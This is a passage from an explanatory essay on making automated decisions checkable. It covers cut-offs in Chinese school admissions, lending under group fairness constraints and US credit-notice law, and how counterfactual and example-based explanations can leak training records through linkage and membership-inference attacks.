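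The second theorem extends this to a whole city. If a single-round procedure is strategy-proof, never assigns a pupil to a school she finds unacceptable, and passes one of the two checks, it sends every pupil to the same school as deferred acceptance with one of the two rules. Hu and Zhang prove this using a general result by Doğan and colleagues about requirements that can be tested on one school's choice at a time.

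The theorems cover only these two instructions, applied to two cut-offs. A city wanting to keep the common rule could publish a third figure, the lowest score that got an open seat before any reserved seats were reopened. In the case where both instructions fail, this figure is 95. A pupil from M would then have an open seat if she scored at least 95, a reserved one if she scored at least 90, and otherwise an open one if she scored at least 85. All three labels would be correct, but the instruction would be longer and the city would have to disclose another pupil's score. The first version of the paper acknowledges that more complex checks could work if cities disclosed more.

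Hu and Zhang recommend the open-first rule, mainly because it leaves reserved seats for lower-scoring pupils who couldn't have won an open one. The rule also shows how much difference the policy makes. If a city reserves half its seats and pupils need only 30 percent of them, the reserve may provoke less opposition. But the rule makes the reserved-seat label more revealing, because anyone known to hold such a seat must have missed the open cut-off, whereas under the reserve-first rule she may be the best pupil in her middle school.

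The open-first rule is also hard to describe, which by the paper's own account makes it hard to introduce. A pupil could check her label in a few seconds and still have little idea how the school arrived at it.

Shenyang and Xiamen make the labels more natural by splitting each high school into an open part and a reserved part, which pupils list separately. A pupil who lists the open part first knows why she got an open seat. The order doesn't affect which school she gets into, but listing the open part first may leave a reserved seat for a schoolmate. Xiamen requires this order, which makes its procedure close to the open-first rule. Shenyang considered the same requirement and decided against it.

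### Shenzhen's reserved round

Shenzhen used the common rule until 2022, when it switched to two rounds, assigning the reserved seats first. In the first version of their paper, Hu and Zhang took this as a sign that verifiability can be a dominant factor in a city's choice of procedure. In the revised version, they say only that the change is consistent with the aim of verifiability. This seems wiser, because they don't quote an official giving this reason in either version.

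If Shenzhen had wanted only verifiability, it could have kept a single round and adopted the reserve-first rule. Hu and Zhang argue that many cities prefer to leave reserved seats for lower scorers, but that doesn't explain Shenzhen's choice very well. Its new procedure also fills reserved seats first, although strong pupils can skip the reserved round if they are confident of winning an open seat.

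The rules for 2025 are in 深圳市教育局's *深圳市2025年优质普通高中部分招生名额分配到初中学校办法* (2025), a notice from the city's education bureau. Every public high school of the academic type reserves 50 percent of its places. An eligible pupil may name one school for the reserved round, and a pupil who gets in takes no part in later rounds. To succeed, she has to:

- have attended her middle school since the first year, with an exception for pupils who moved to Shenzhen by the start of the third
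- reach the high school's minimum score for the reserved round
- get a place before higher-scoring schoolmates fill the seats reserved for their middle school
- earn at least a C+ in the main subjects and a C in sport, if the high school is in the top provincial category

For an established school, the minimum score is the average of its main-round cut-offs over the previous three years, minus 20 points. If those cut-offs were 540, 546 and 549, the minimum would be 525. This is an absolute standard because it doesn't depend on this year's applicants. Only a pupil who lost a place to her own schoolmates needs to be given a cut-off based on another pupil's current score.

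These checks are easy, but the procedure can still leave a pupil worse off than necessary. Suppose Lan scores 580 and most wants to go to Riverside. To be safe, she names Hilltop in the reserved round and gets in. Riverside's open cut-off is then set at 578. The city has followed its rules exactly, and Lan can confirm that, but she would have got into Riverside if she had skipped the reserved round. Under a single-round procedure with one of the two verifiable rules, she would not have had to take that risk.

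Shenzhen kept this arrangement in 2026 under a new name, as 周 (2026), in *深圳市普通高中名额分配批次录取结束，可以这样查询结果*, reported when the reserved round ended that July.

### Checking the result and checking the procedure

All of these checks assume that the published cut-offs are true and that the city ran the procedure it announced. Hakimov and Raghavan (2023), in *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions*, separate two doubts a pupil might have. The "verifiability problem" is whether the authority worked out her result correctly, and the "transparency problem" is whether it used the promised procedure at all.

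Cut-offs solve the first problem but not always the second. Suppose schools A and B have one place each and rank pupils differently, perhaps because they give points for living nearby. Lin has 80 points at A and 90 at B, but prefers A. Wei has 90 points at A and 80 at B, but prefers B. Under deferred acceptance they would apply to different schools, so both would get their first choice.

Suppose the authority secretly lets the schools choose first. A takes Wei and B takes Lin. The authority truthfully publishes a cut-off of 90 for each school. Lin sees that her 80 was too low for A and Wei sees that his 80 was too low for B, so both checks pass. Yet both pupils get their second choice, although the promised procedure would have given them their first.

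Hakimov and Raghavan's other remedy changes how pupils state their preferences. Roughly, a pupil names one school at a time instead of submitting a complete list, and she learns something from each response. Going through this process can also solve the verifiability problem, even without cut-offs. Hakimov and Raghavan first called such procedures "predictable", and the final version of *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions* calls them "single-school" procedures.

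Their main result is that the two remedies together solve the transparency problem. According to a summary of a talk by Hakimov at HEC Lausanne, an authority could not switch procedures or give pupils false information without being detected. One plausible reason is that anything the authority tells one pupil has to fit the cut-offs everybody sees. To send Wei to A, for example, it would have to tell Lin that A had rejected her when nobody else had applied there. Neither remedy requires the authority to disclose other pupils' preferences or their priorities at each school.

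Hakimov and Raghavan also ran a laboratory experiment based on deferred acceptance. They compared several ways of running the procedure and tested how well participants could use the feedback to verify their own results. They report strong support for their solutions. This evidence is valuable because a check does little good if pupils can't carry it out.

In a separate experiment, Bó and Hakimov (2019), in *Iterative Versus Standard Deferred Acceptance*, found that applying to one school at a time also led to stable results significantly more often than submitting a full list. They attribute the difference to more participants applying truthfully. But a city using this method would have to run several rounds of applications and keep pupils involved throughout.

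### How many pupils would have to compare notes

Lin and Wei could discover the switch by talking to each other. With both lists and all four scores, they could run deferred acceptance themselves and see that it gives a different result. Grigoryan and Möller's theory of auditability, which Hu and Zhang cite as related work, covers how many people must pool their information to detect a departure from the promised procedure.

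For deferred acceptance, the number can be large. Suppose there is also a third pupil, Yun, and a third school, C. Lin's first choice is A and her second is B. Wei's are B and C, and Yun's are C and A. Each pupil has the highest score at their second-choice school. The authority again ignores the promised procedure and gives each of them their second choice.

If Lin and Wei share their information, they still can't prove that the authority cheated, because Yun might have listed A first. In that case, she would have pushed Lin out of A, Lin would have pushed Wei out of B, and an honest procedure would have produced this result. The same is true of any other pair, so all three pupils have to share their information. In a ring of fifty pupils built the same way, forty-nine could not prove that the authority had cheated.

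Such rings can't form if every school ranks pupils by the same exam score and reserves no seats, because Lin can't rank above Wei at one school and below him at another. Reserved seats can make them possible again, because each pupil may qualify for a reserved seat at the school the other wants.

Exposing a false cut-off takes fewer people. When Riverside secretly admitted a pupil from M with a score of 550, she and Lan could have exposed the false cut-off just by comparing scores. But Lan wouldn't have known whom to ask, and the pupil from M would have risked her own place.

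Pupils also can't use the cut-offs to detect a mistake in somebody else's file, just as Ines couldn't detect one in Tomas's. A family might, for instance, lie about which school district it lives in. *Selective Verification in Centralized Admissions* (2026) examines which claims to priority an authority has to check. Shenzhen relies partly on publicity. 深圳市教育局 requires each middle school to vet which of its pupils are eligible for the reserved round and post their names for a week, presumably so that others can object. Schoolmates can then catch someone who joined the school too late, without seeing anybody's score.

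### A category with one or two places

Some reserved categories are far smaller than a high school's pool of open seats. 深圳市教育局's *深圳市2025年部分公办普通高中学校指标生招生计划表* (2025) lists 5,010 reserved places at 11 Shenzhen high schools, divided between pupils with local household registration or equivalent status and pupils without it. One school has 40 places for the second group, to be spread across all the city's middle schools.

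If the city shares out 40 reserved places in proportion to each middle school's number of exam candidates, a school with 3 percent of the candidates is due 1.2 places, which the city rounds down to one. A school with 1 percent is due 0.4, which rounds down to none. Within each district, the city pools the schools that round down to none, and they share the total number of places they are due, with a minimum of one.

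When a category has a single place, its cut-off is the exam score of the pupil who got it. Her schoolmates probably know who she is because they know which high school she will attend. Hu and Zhang note in their first version that Chinese authorities customarily disclose the identities of pupils in reserved seats, though in the revised version they assume that the authorities publish only cut-offs. Anyone who has both her name and the cut-off can learn her exam score and that she has no local registration.

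With two places, outsiders can't tell which of the two pupils scored exactly the cut-off. The pupil with the higher score sees that the cut-off isn't her score, so it must be the other pupil's. The pupil with the lower score recognises the cut-off as her own and learns only that the other scored at least as high.

India's system could raise the same problem because it publishes cut-offs for each combination of category, institution and programme. Each further subdivision gives applicants a more relevant figure but bases it on fewer people.

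A city could keep a lone pupil's exact score private without weakening the check, because a cut-off doesn't have to be anyone's score. Suppose she scored 612 and the highest-scoring schoolmate who wanted the place but didn't get it scored 598. Any whole number from 599 to 612 would separate them. If the city published 604 instead of 612, every pupil's check would give the same result, and the schoolmate would learn only that the winner scored at least 604.

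The city would have to choose the cut-off it reports at random. If it always used the midpoint, 605, a pupil who knew she was the runner-up could double it, subtract her own 598 and get 612, the lowest admitted score. The method also fails when the two scores are close. If the runner-up had scored 611, the only cut-off that works would be 612.

Sending each cut-off only to the pupils in that category would keep it out of the newspapers, but those pupils are the schoolmates most likely to know whose score it is.

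## Loans decided under a group fairness constraint

Unlike a school with limited places, a lender can usually accept everyone who is likely enough to repay, so it can explain a refusal using a fixed standard and the applicant's own figures. If the lender adopts a group fairness constraint, such as equal acceptance rates for men and women, an applicant's result also depends on how likely hundreds of other people are to repay. The lender can summarise their effect in one number without naming anyone, but it may have to mention the applicant's own group, which causes legal problems in the United States.

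### Two lines for one loan

Suppose, with made-up figures, that a lender earns $200 on a loan if the borrower repays it and loses $800 if she doesn't. If *r* is an applicant's probability of repaying, the lender expects to make

200*r* − 800(1 − *r*) = 1,000(*r* − 0.80) dollars,

so it breaks even at a probability of 0.80. It has 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 are men (group A) and 200 are women (group B). With one line at 0.80, it accepts 520 men and 100 women, which is 65 percent of the men and 50 percent of the women.

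Suppose the lender charges itself $160 for every percentage point of difference between those two rates. Accepting one more man raises the men's rate by 0.125 points and adds $20 to the penalty, so the lender accepts him only if it expects to make more than $20 on his loan. That puts the line for men at 0.82. Accepting one more woman raises the women's rate by 0.5 points and cuts the penalty by $80, so the lender accepts her if it expects to lose less than $80 on her loan. The line for women falls to 0.72.

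The general rule follows in the same way. Let *c* be the break-even probability, and let *p_A* and *p_B* be the groups' shares of all applicants. The lender maximises

(average of *r* − *c*, counting refused applicants as zero) − λ × (A's acceptance rate − B's acceptance rate),

where λ is the penalty per applicant on a gap of 100 percentage points, in the same units as *r* − *c*. As long as group A has the higher acceptance rate, the best rule is:

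- accept someone from A if *r* > *c* + λ/*p_A*
- accept someone from B if *r* > *c* − λ/*p_B*

A penalty of $160 a point corresponds to a λ of 0.016, so the line is 0.80 + 0.016/0.8 = 0.82 for men and 0.80 − 0.016/0.2 = 0.72 for women. The women's line moves four times as far because there are a quarter as many women as men, so each woman has four times the effect on her group's rate.

### What λ says about everyone else

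A lender can set the penalty λ as a policy and accept whatever gap remains between the groups' rates. If it insists on equal rates, it has to raise λ until the gap closes, and the value required depends on all the applicants.

| λ | Line for men | Line for women | Men accepted | Women accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 65% | 50% |
| 0.008 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 62.5% | 55% |
| 0.016 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 60% | 60% |

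Victor, one of the 800 men, has a probability of 0.81. The lender would expect to make $10 on his loan, but it refuses him because of the constraint. It could write:

> We estimate that you have an 81 percent chance of repaying. We break even at 80 percent, so we would have lent to you if we had considered only repayment. We also accept men and women at the same rate. To do that, we accepted men above 82 percent and women above 72 percent, which was 60 percent of each group.

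This explanation gives the real reason without comparing the applicant with anyone else. The repayment probabilities of 999 other people affect it only through λ, and very different sets of applicants could produce the same λ. If only a few women applied, though, the cut-off for women would be close to one woman's repayment probability, much as the hardship fund's cut-off was Tomas's score.

If the lender also publishes the groups' shares, Victor can check that the two cutoffs are consistent. The men's cutoff is 0.02 above the break-even point and the women's is 0.08 below it. Multiplying each distance by the group's share, 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women, gives 0.016 in both cases. A lender that had raised the men's cutoff to 0.85 for some other reason would fail this check unless it also gave a false figure for the women's cutoff, the shares or the break-even point. But Victor can't confirm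 the 60 percent acceptance rates, so he can't tell whether the lender needed a λ as high as 0.016.

### Who has to hear about their group

The letter mentions that Victor is a man, as any accurate explanation of his refusal must. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, define an explanation as a smallest set of facts about a person that guarantees the decision. They use Darwiche and Hirth's theorem that a decision depends on a protected trait exactly when every such explanation includes that trait. Victor's 0.81 alone doesn't guarantee a refusal, because a woman with 0.81 gets the loan.

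Other men don't need to hear about the constraint.

| Probability of repaying | Man | Woman | Either, without the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.72 | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| 0.72 to 0.80 | Refused | Accepted | Refused |
| 0.80 to 0.82 | Refused | Accepted | Accepted |
| Above 0.82 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

The lender can simply tell a man with a 0.70 probability of repayment that his probability was too low. A refusal is harder to explain to a man with 0.75, because the lender would have refused him even without the fairness constraint but, under the constraint, would have given him the loan if he were a woman. If the lender tells him only about the break-even point, it leaves out the effect of his sex, which he would probably want to know.

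The lender could also close the gap without refusing anyone it would otherwise have accepted, by leaving the men's line at 0.80 and lowering the women's line until 65 percent of women got loans. If probabilities are evenly spread in this range, that line would be 0.68. The constraint would then cost the lender $1,800 in expected profit, compared with $1,200 for the lines at 0.82 and 0.72. But the lender would never have to tell a man that he was creditworthy and was refused a loan because of a fairness rule.

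### Equal opportunity

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object that requiring equal acceptance rates across groups can forbid even perfect predictions. If 80 percent of the men and 75 percent of the women would repay, a lender that accepted exactly those people would break the rule. Their alternative, *equal opportunity*, requires equal acceptance rates across groups only among the people who would repay.

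The lines follow from the same reasoning, except that accepting an applicant now moves the relevant rate in proportion to her probability of repaying. Let *q_A* be the share of all applicants who are in group A and would repay, and define *q_B* in the same way. If A has the higher rate, the lender should:

- accept someone from A if *r* > *c* / (1 − λ/*q_A*)
- accept someone from B if *r* > *c* / (1 + λ/*q_B*)

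With those repayment rates, *q_A* is 0.64 and *q_B* is 0.15. A λ of 0.016 then gives lines of about 0.82 and 0.72 again, so Victor would still be refused a loan and his letter would hardly change.

Equal acceptance rates among the men and women who would repay are much harder to check than equal acceptance rates overall. An auditor can count how many men and women a lender accepted, but not how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, because they never got a loan. The lender has to predict this, and if its predictions underestimate how likely women are to repay, the rates can look equal when they aren't.

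### A constraint that acts only in training

A lender can instead apply the penalty while fitting its model, so that the program searches for a formula that predicts repayment well and keeps the gap between men and women small. The finished formula doesn't use the applicant's sex, and every applicant faces the same cutoff.

Suppose the formula without a constraint would be

0.50 + 0.02 × (years in current job) + 0.01 × (years of on-time payments).

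Men in the lender's records have usually been in their jobs longer. With the constraint, the program settles on

0.45 + 0.01 × (years in current job) + 0.02 × (years of on-time payments).

If Victor has 10 years in his job and 11 years of on-time payments, the constraint lowers his score from 0.81 to 0.77, so he no longer qualifies for a loan when the cutoff is 0.80. A woman with the same record no longer qualifies either, although the constraint was meant to help women. A man with 2 years in his job and 17 years of on-time payments now qualifies because his score rises from 0.71 to 0.81.

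Victor's sex therefore no longer belongs in the explanation. The lender could tell him that time in a job counts for less than it would if the formula aimed only at accuracy. But a trait can still have an effect when it is left out of a formula. Sonna and Grastien describe a model, based on a German credit dataset, that rates a man called Yahya as a good risk. The explanation cites facts such as his marital status and the purpose of his loan, but not his sex. No woman in the dataset is both single and borrowing for a car, so the explanation can apply only to men. Sonna and Grastien also prove that where other facts can stand in for a protected trait in this way, one can build two models that make the same decision about every real person, though only one uses the trait.

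It is also harder to tell whether Victor was denied a loan because of the constraint. With separate lines, the answer was simple arithmetic, because his 0.81 stayed the same and only the line moved. Now the lender has to compare its model with one it never used, and it has to choose that model's data and settings. A simple formula like the one above usually has a single best fit, so the same data and settings give the same answer each time. Larger models are often trained from random starting values with the data in random order, so two runs can be equally accurate overall and still give different decisions for people near the line.

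Suppose the lender trains 20 models without the constraint and 20 with it. If 11 of the unconstrained models and 8 of the constrained ones approve Victor's loan, the lender shouldn't tell him that he was denied because of the constraint, since the difference could easily be chance. If all 20 unconstrained models approve it and none of the constrained ones do, the claim is well supported. A lender that trains only one model of each kind can't tell these situations apart.

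### Reasons for refusal under US law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that implements it, require American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days.

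A lender that refuses credit must give the principal reasons. Citing its internal policies or saying that the applicant missed a qualifying score isn't enough. Ines's explanation, "you scored 62 and the lowest winning score was 70", would therefore not be enough for a credit refusal, and Victor's letter would have to add the facts behind his 81 percent.

According to the official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if its connection with repayment is unclear to the applicant. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough.

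The commentary suggests two ways for a lender with a scoring system to choose which reasons to give, and both use other applicants' data. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. In this made-up example, the two methods give different reasons.

| Points for | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
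|---|---|---|---|
| Length of employment | 12 | 20 | 14 |
| Payment history | 30 | 33 | 38 |
| Existing debts | 18 | 19 | 17 |

The applicant's biggest shortfall is in length of employment when she is compared with people who just passed, but in payment history when she is compared with everyone. A lender could lawfully list either factor first. If it lists employment first, she can check whether the lender has her dates right, but not whether employment was her biggest shortfall, because she sees only the name of the factor.

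These US notices disclose less than the EU Court required in CK's case. The "procedure and principles actually applied" to Victor would arguably include the fairness constraint. A US lender can give "length of employment" as the only reason, at least when the constraint is applied only in training, because the model doesn't score the constraint as a factor.

### The guidance on complex algorithms

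The CFPB issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complex models. The first says that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). The second addresses lenders that tick reasons on the regulator's sample forms when those reasons don't accurately describe the decision (CFPB, 2023). When it announced the second circular, the CFPB gave the example of a lender that lowers someone's credit limit because of her spending. "Purchasing history" would probably be too general, and the lender would have to say more about the behaviour that counted against her.

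The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The agency said it might later reissue some of the withdrawn guidance, according to *Federal Regulatory Developments*, a summary by the law firm WBK.

The withdrawal removed the regulator's interpretation, but Regulation B still requires specific and accurate reasons, with no exception for complex models. A lender that gave "purchasing history" as a reason today would have a somewhat better chance of defending it, since no current circular describes that reason as too vague. Outsiders will also have less information about refusals. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a May 2026 rule removed the reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans.

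### Groups a lender may not use

ECOA forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people who receive public assistance or have exercised certain consumer rights. A credit scoring system may not use any of these traits as a variable except age, which it may use to favour elderly applicants. Separate cutoffs for men and women would therefore be illegal in ordinary US lending, however the lender explained them.

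Lenders could formerly consider group membership more freely in *special purpose credit programs*, which serve people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April, bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide eligibility for these programs. Programs run by non-profit organisations or expressly authorised by law are exempt. A lender must still notify an applicant whom a program rejects for being outside the eligible group, so it can lawfully give group membership as the reason in that notice.

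The same rule changed the law on *disparate impact*, which is liability for a neutral policy that disproportionately hurts one group without a good enough justification. Regulation B had recognised this liability since 1977 as the "effects test", but it now states that the test doesn't apply under ECOA. The CFPB argues that ECOA never mentions the effects of a lender's actions, unlike the employment and housing laws under which the Supreme Court has accepted such claims. Opponents cite a 1976 Senate report that says courts and agencies may look at the effects of a lender's practices. The National Fair Housing Alliance, which is suing to overturn the rule, objects that neither the statute nor the court decisions had changed.

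Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law firm's blog, reports that the rule took effect on 21 July and that the challengers didn't ask the court to suspend it. The two sides will exchange written arguments until 12 January 2027. According to the blog, the case will probably reach the Supreme Court eventually, and the CFPB may well win there. As of December 2026, lenders have to follow the new rule.

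Lenders have therefore lost one legal reason to narrow gaps between groups, although mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and some state laws allow them too. Some commenters on the CFPB's proposal argued that disparate-impact liability doesn't set applicants against each other, because they aren't competing for a limited number of loans. That is true if a lender closes the gap only by accepting more women. But with cutoffs at 0.82 and 0.72, Victor loses a loan he would otherwise have got.

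### Whether a candid letter invites a claim

If a US lender used separate cutoffs for men and women, the decision itself would be unlawful, so the lender couldn't write Victor a lawful letter explaining it. Giving his sex as a reason would admit discrimination in writing, and omitting it would hide a principal reason, which Regulation B also forbids.

The risk is less clear when the constraint applies only during training. The lender could lawfully give Victor "length of employment" as a reason. If it also told him that it had trained the model to narrow the gap between men and women, it would give him evidence of its intentions, which people claiming deliberate discrimination often lack. The revised commentary on Regulation B still prohibits neutral criteria that work as proxies for a protected trait if the lender designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging"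 people because of that trait.

Victor's lawyer could argue that the lender reduced the weight on years in a job because men have more of them. The lender could answer that those years are a sign of creditworthiness, not a stand-in for sex, and that it would also have refused a woman with his record. The lender seems to have the better argument, since the prohibition covers only criteria that work as proxies. But in its explanation of the rule, the CFPB objects strongly to lenders "balancing" outcomes between groups. When several commenters asked it to confirm that lenders may still measure how their policies affect different groups, it declined to add anything to the rule. A cautious lender would probably not tell Victor about the reduced weight.

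Telling Victor that a model without the constraint would have accepted him is even riskier, because it also shows him what he lost. The statement might not be true if the result changes from one training run to the next. The lender would be safer publishing a general description of the constraint, with the acceptance rates before and after it was applied, and not mentioning it in individual letters. Even that description would reveal the constraint's aim to anyone thinking of suing.

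Being open with applicants is less risky for a lender when the groups aren't legally protected. A lender that kept acceptance rates equal between towns and villages could probably tell a refused applicant the approval cutoffs for both groups, unless living in a village was a proxy for something like race or national origin.

A general description wouldn't tell Victor whether the constraint affected him. Suárez Ferreira and colleagues note that relying on trust isn't always a problem, since people take prescribed medicines without testing them because the drugs meet set standards and the prescriber is qualified and accountable. The researchers argue that automated decisions don't yet have comparable oversight, so people need ways to check for themselves. For Victor, the most useful substitute would be an auditor who could retrain the model with and without the constraint and see how often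 his result changed.

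## How explanations expose other people's records

A lender's letter to Victor can disclose another person's data even if it discusses only his own. If the lender uses machine learning, its model is a program that works out a formula from the records of past borrowers, called the training data. An explanation can reveal something about those borrowers by showing one of their records, recommending a profile copied from one, or recommending a change whose size depends on whether a particular person was in the training data.

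### Past cases as reasons

An example-based explanation shows the applicant the past cases that most influenced the decision. To find them, a program removes one record at a time from the training data, retrains the model and measures how much the applicant's result changes.

In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) tested how much explanations reveal when they cite the training records that most influenced a result. They trained simple models on 2,000 records at a time, taken either from a dataset of patients with diabetes at 130 US hospitals or from the 1994 US census. In their test, an attacker who already has a person's details submits them to the model. If that person's record is in the training data, it often strongly influences her own result, so the explanation includes it. When each explanation cited five cases, the attack exposed 63 percent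 of the patients and 21 percent of the people in the census data. The attacker then knows for certain that an exposed person is in the training data and, if it is the hospital data, that she has diabetes.

| | Share of the data | Exposed when the explanation shows one case | Exposed when it shows five |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All patients** | 100% | 33% | 63% |
| Children up to 10 | 0.2% | 61% | 100% |
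| African American | 19% | 36% | 66% |
| Hispanic | 2% | 40% | 61% |
| Asian American | 0.6% | 33% | 70% |
| **Everyone in the census data** | 100% | 10% | 21% |
| Aged 10 to 20 | 5% | 0% | 1% |
| Black | 10% | 9% | 16% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 3% | 21% | 40% |

The figures only partly support Shokri and colleagues' conclusion that minorities run a higher risk of exposure. Black people in the census data were safer than average, and young people were almost completely safe. The model predicted who earned more than $50,000, and hardly anyone under 20 did, so it could rely on that pattern without depending on any one young person's record. People who don't fit a pattern seem to be the most exposed, and members of small groups are often among them. Some of the groups are also tiny, such as children up to 10, who make up about four of every 2,000 patients.

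An attacker can also try to reconstruct the training data without starting from anyone's details. One method recovered 1,790 of 1,800 images of dogs and fish, but only 4 or 5 percent of the hospital and census records.

### Fiona's salary in Lisa's letter

A counterfactual explanation can expose another person's record, although it looks safer because it discusses only the applicant's own data. Some programs produce it by finding the most similar person whom the model accepts and listing the differences. This is fast, and the recommended profile is realistic because a real person has it. Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022), in *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations*, showed that the recipient can sometimes work out who that person is, which they call an explanation linkage attack. This account is shortened from the example in Goethals's thesis, *Explaining prediction models to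 address ethical issues in business and society* (2024).

| Name (deleted from the data) | Age | Sex | City | Income | Relationship | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiona | 24 | F | Antwerp | $60,000 | Single | Accepted |
| Gina | 27 | F | Antwerp | $80,000 | Married | Accepted |
| Ingrid | 26 | F | Antwerp | $60,000 | Single | Refused |
| Hilda | 38 | F | Brussels | $60,000 | Widowed | Refused |
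| Edward | 70 | M | Brussels | $90,000 | Single | Accepted |

Lisa is 21, single, lives in Brussels and earns $50,000. The lender refuses her and writes: "If you were three years older, lived in Antwerp and earned $10,000 more, you would have got the loan." Lisa applies these changes to her own details and gets a 24-year-old woman in Antwerp who earns $60,000. If she knows who is in the data, and their ages, sexes and cities, she can tell that this is Fiona. She now knows Fiona's income. She also knows that Fiona is single, because the program would have listed any difference between them and the letter doesn't mention relationship status.

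The attack assumes that Lisa knows who the past applicants are. A stranger would find too many 24-year-old women in Antwerp to pick out Fiona, but a colleague who knows that she borrowed from this lender could identify her. The risk also depends on how much public information the records contain. In a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, 84 percent had a unique combination of the eight attributes that the researchers treated as public, including job and housing. In the census data, which had almost 49,000 people and five such attributes, 3 percent did.

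### Hiding Fiona among similar people

Goethals and colleagues propose making each counterfactual *k*-anonymous, meaning its public details fit at least *k* people in the data. Their program, CF-K, would combine Fiona's and Gina's ages into a range, so Lisa's counterfactual would be "three to six years older". The resulting profile, a woman in Antwerp aged 24 to 27, fits Fiona, Gina and Ingrid.

The income and relationship status are still Fiona's. If Lisa knows that Gina is married and that the lender refused Ingrid, she can identify Fiona. Goethals acknowledges that *k*-anonymity can fail when an attacker has background knowledge or combines several explanations.

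The advice is also less reliable. In the example, the model would accept a single woman in Antwerp earning $60,000 if she were 24 or 25, but not if she were 26 or 27. Only two of the four ages in the range would get Lisa the loan, so the explanation has a "pureness" of 50 percent.

A second measure, information loss, shows how vague the public details have become. For a number such as age, it is the width of the range in the explanation divided by the width of the range in the whole dataset. Ages in the full example run from 23 to 70, so the three-year range in Lisa's letter has an information loss of 3/47, or 6.4 percent. The letter gives sex and city exactly, so their loss is zero and the average over the three details is 2.1 percent.

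The table compares CF-K with the older approach of making the whole dataset *k*-anonymous first, both with *k* set to 10.

| Dataset | Information loss, CF-K | Information loss, whole dataset | Pureness, CF-K | Pureness, whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.6% | 16.0% | 99.8% | 90.3% |
| Contraceptive choice | 3.8% | 7.1% | 93.2% | 69.2% |
| German credit | 21.4% | 59.6% | 98.5% | 90.5% |
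| Heart disease | 2.8% | 53.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Hospital costs | 3.4% | 26.0% | 91.4% | 63.8% |
| Informs (income) | 10.0% | 36.3% | 85.3% | 72.4% |

CF-K does better because it only has to blur the records it uses. But even with CF-K, about one in seven of the recommended profiles in the Informs data would lead to a refusal. A lender could avoid this by checking every combination in the range before sending the letter, but it might then need a narrower range that fits fewer people.

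In five of the six datasets, the explanations had higher information loss for the minority group, meaning the smallest category of a trait such as sex, race or religion. Fewer people have the same public details as someone in this group, so the program has to widen the ranges further to find ten who fit. Pureness did not differ between the groups.

### What the distance to a loan reveals

A program can also invent a counterfactual instead of copying one. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) showed that even an invented counterfactual can help an attacker guess whether someone is in the training data, which researchers call *membership inference*.

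A model learns a boundary between the people it accepts and the people it refuses. Training tends to push this boundary away from the records in the training data. A refused person whose record is there may therefore need a bigger change than a similar person whose record isn't. The attacker submits somebody's details *x*, receives the counterfactual *x′*, and guesses that she is in the data if

c(x, x′) ≥ τ,

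where *c* measures the distance between the two profiles and τ is a threshold the attacker chooses. A better version of the test adapts to the person. The attacker trains several models on similar data without her record and measures her distance from acceptance in each. If the lender's model gives an unusual distance, she is probably in its training data.

An attacker who already has a person's details needs only one counterfactual explanation to learn whether the lender trained its model on her record. The attacker learns nothing else about her, but this can still be sensitive because it may show that she once borrowed money from the lender.

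Pawelczyk and colleagues trained neural networks on 5,000 records from each of three datasets and tried three ways of producing counterfactuals. The table shows the share of people in the training data whom the better test correctly identified when it wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else. At that error rate, guessing would identify 1 percent of the people in the training data.

| Dataset | Wachter and colleagues' method | Random search | Generative model |
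|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 1.6% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Home-equity loans | 1.4% | 3.7% | 5.1% |
| Diabetes patients | 1.1% | 1.6% | Found no counterfactuals |

The paper's abstract describes "significant privacy leakage", which fits the home-equity loans but is too strong for the other two datasets. How worrying 5.1 percent is depends on what share of the people the attacker checks are in the training data. If half are, about 84 percent of the people the test flags are in the training data, but if only one in ten is, that falls to 36 percent.

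With the generative model, which looks for realistic profiles, the test worked in reverse because people in the training data were closer to their counterfactuals than people outside it. The researchers say this happened because generative models tend to produce examples that resemble their training data. If so, making invented counterfactuals more realistic can also make them reveal more about the training data.

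### Why simple models leak less

Shokri and colleagues also tested explanations that score each feature by how strongly it affected the result. These scores tend to vary less for people in the training data. An attack based on this difference did better than guessing on shopping records with 600 features and Texas hospital stays with 6,170 features, but not on the diabetes and census data.

Memorisation is probably the main reason. The Texas model was 98 percent accurate on its training records but only 52 percent accurate on new ones. The census model was 85 percent accurate on both, so it treated people in its training data much like anyone else. In tests on artificial data, Pawelczyk and colleagues likewise found that their attack worked better with more features.

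A lender with a simple formula and many customers therefore seems to face little risk from membership inference. For example, Victor's lender can use the formula it trained under the fairness constraint to calculate that three more years in his job would take him from 0.77 to the cutoff of 0.80, without looking up any past borrower.

A simple model does not make it safe to show past cases, though. The diabetes and census data resisted the attack on feature scores, but example-based explanations exposed 63 percent of the people in the diabetes data and 21 percent of those in the census data.

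### Attacks in 2026

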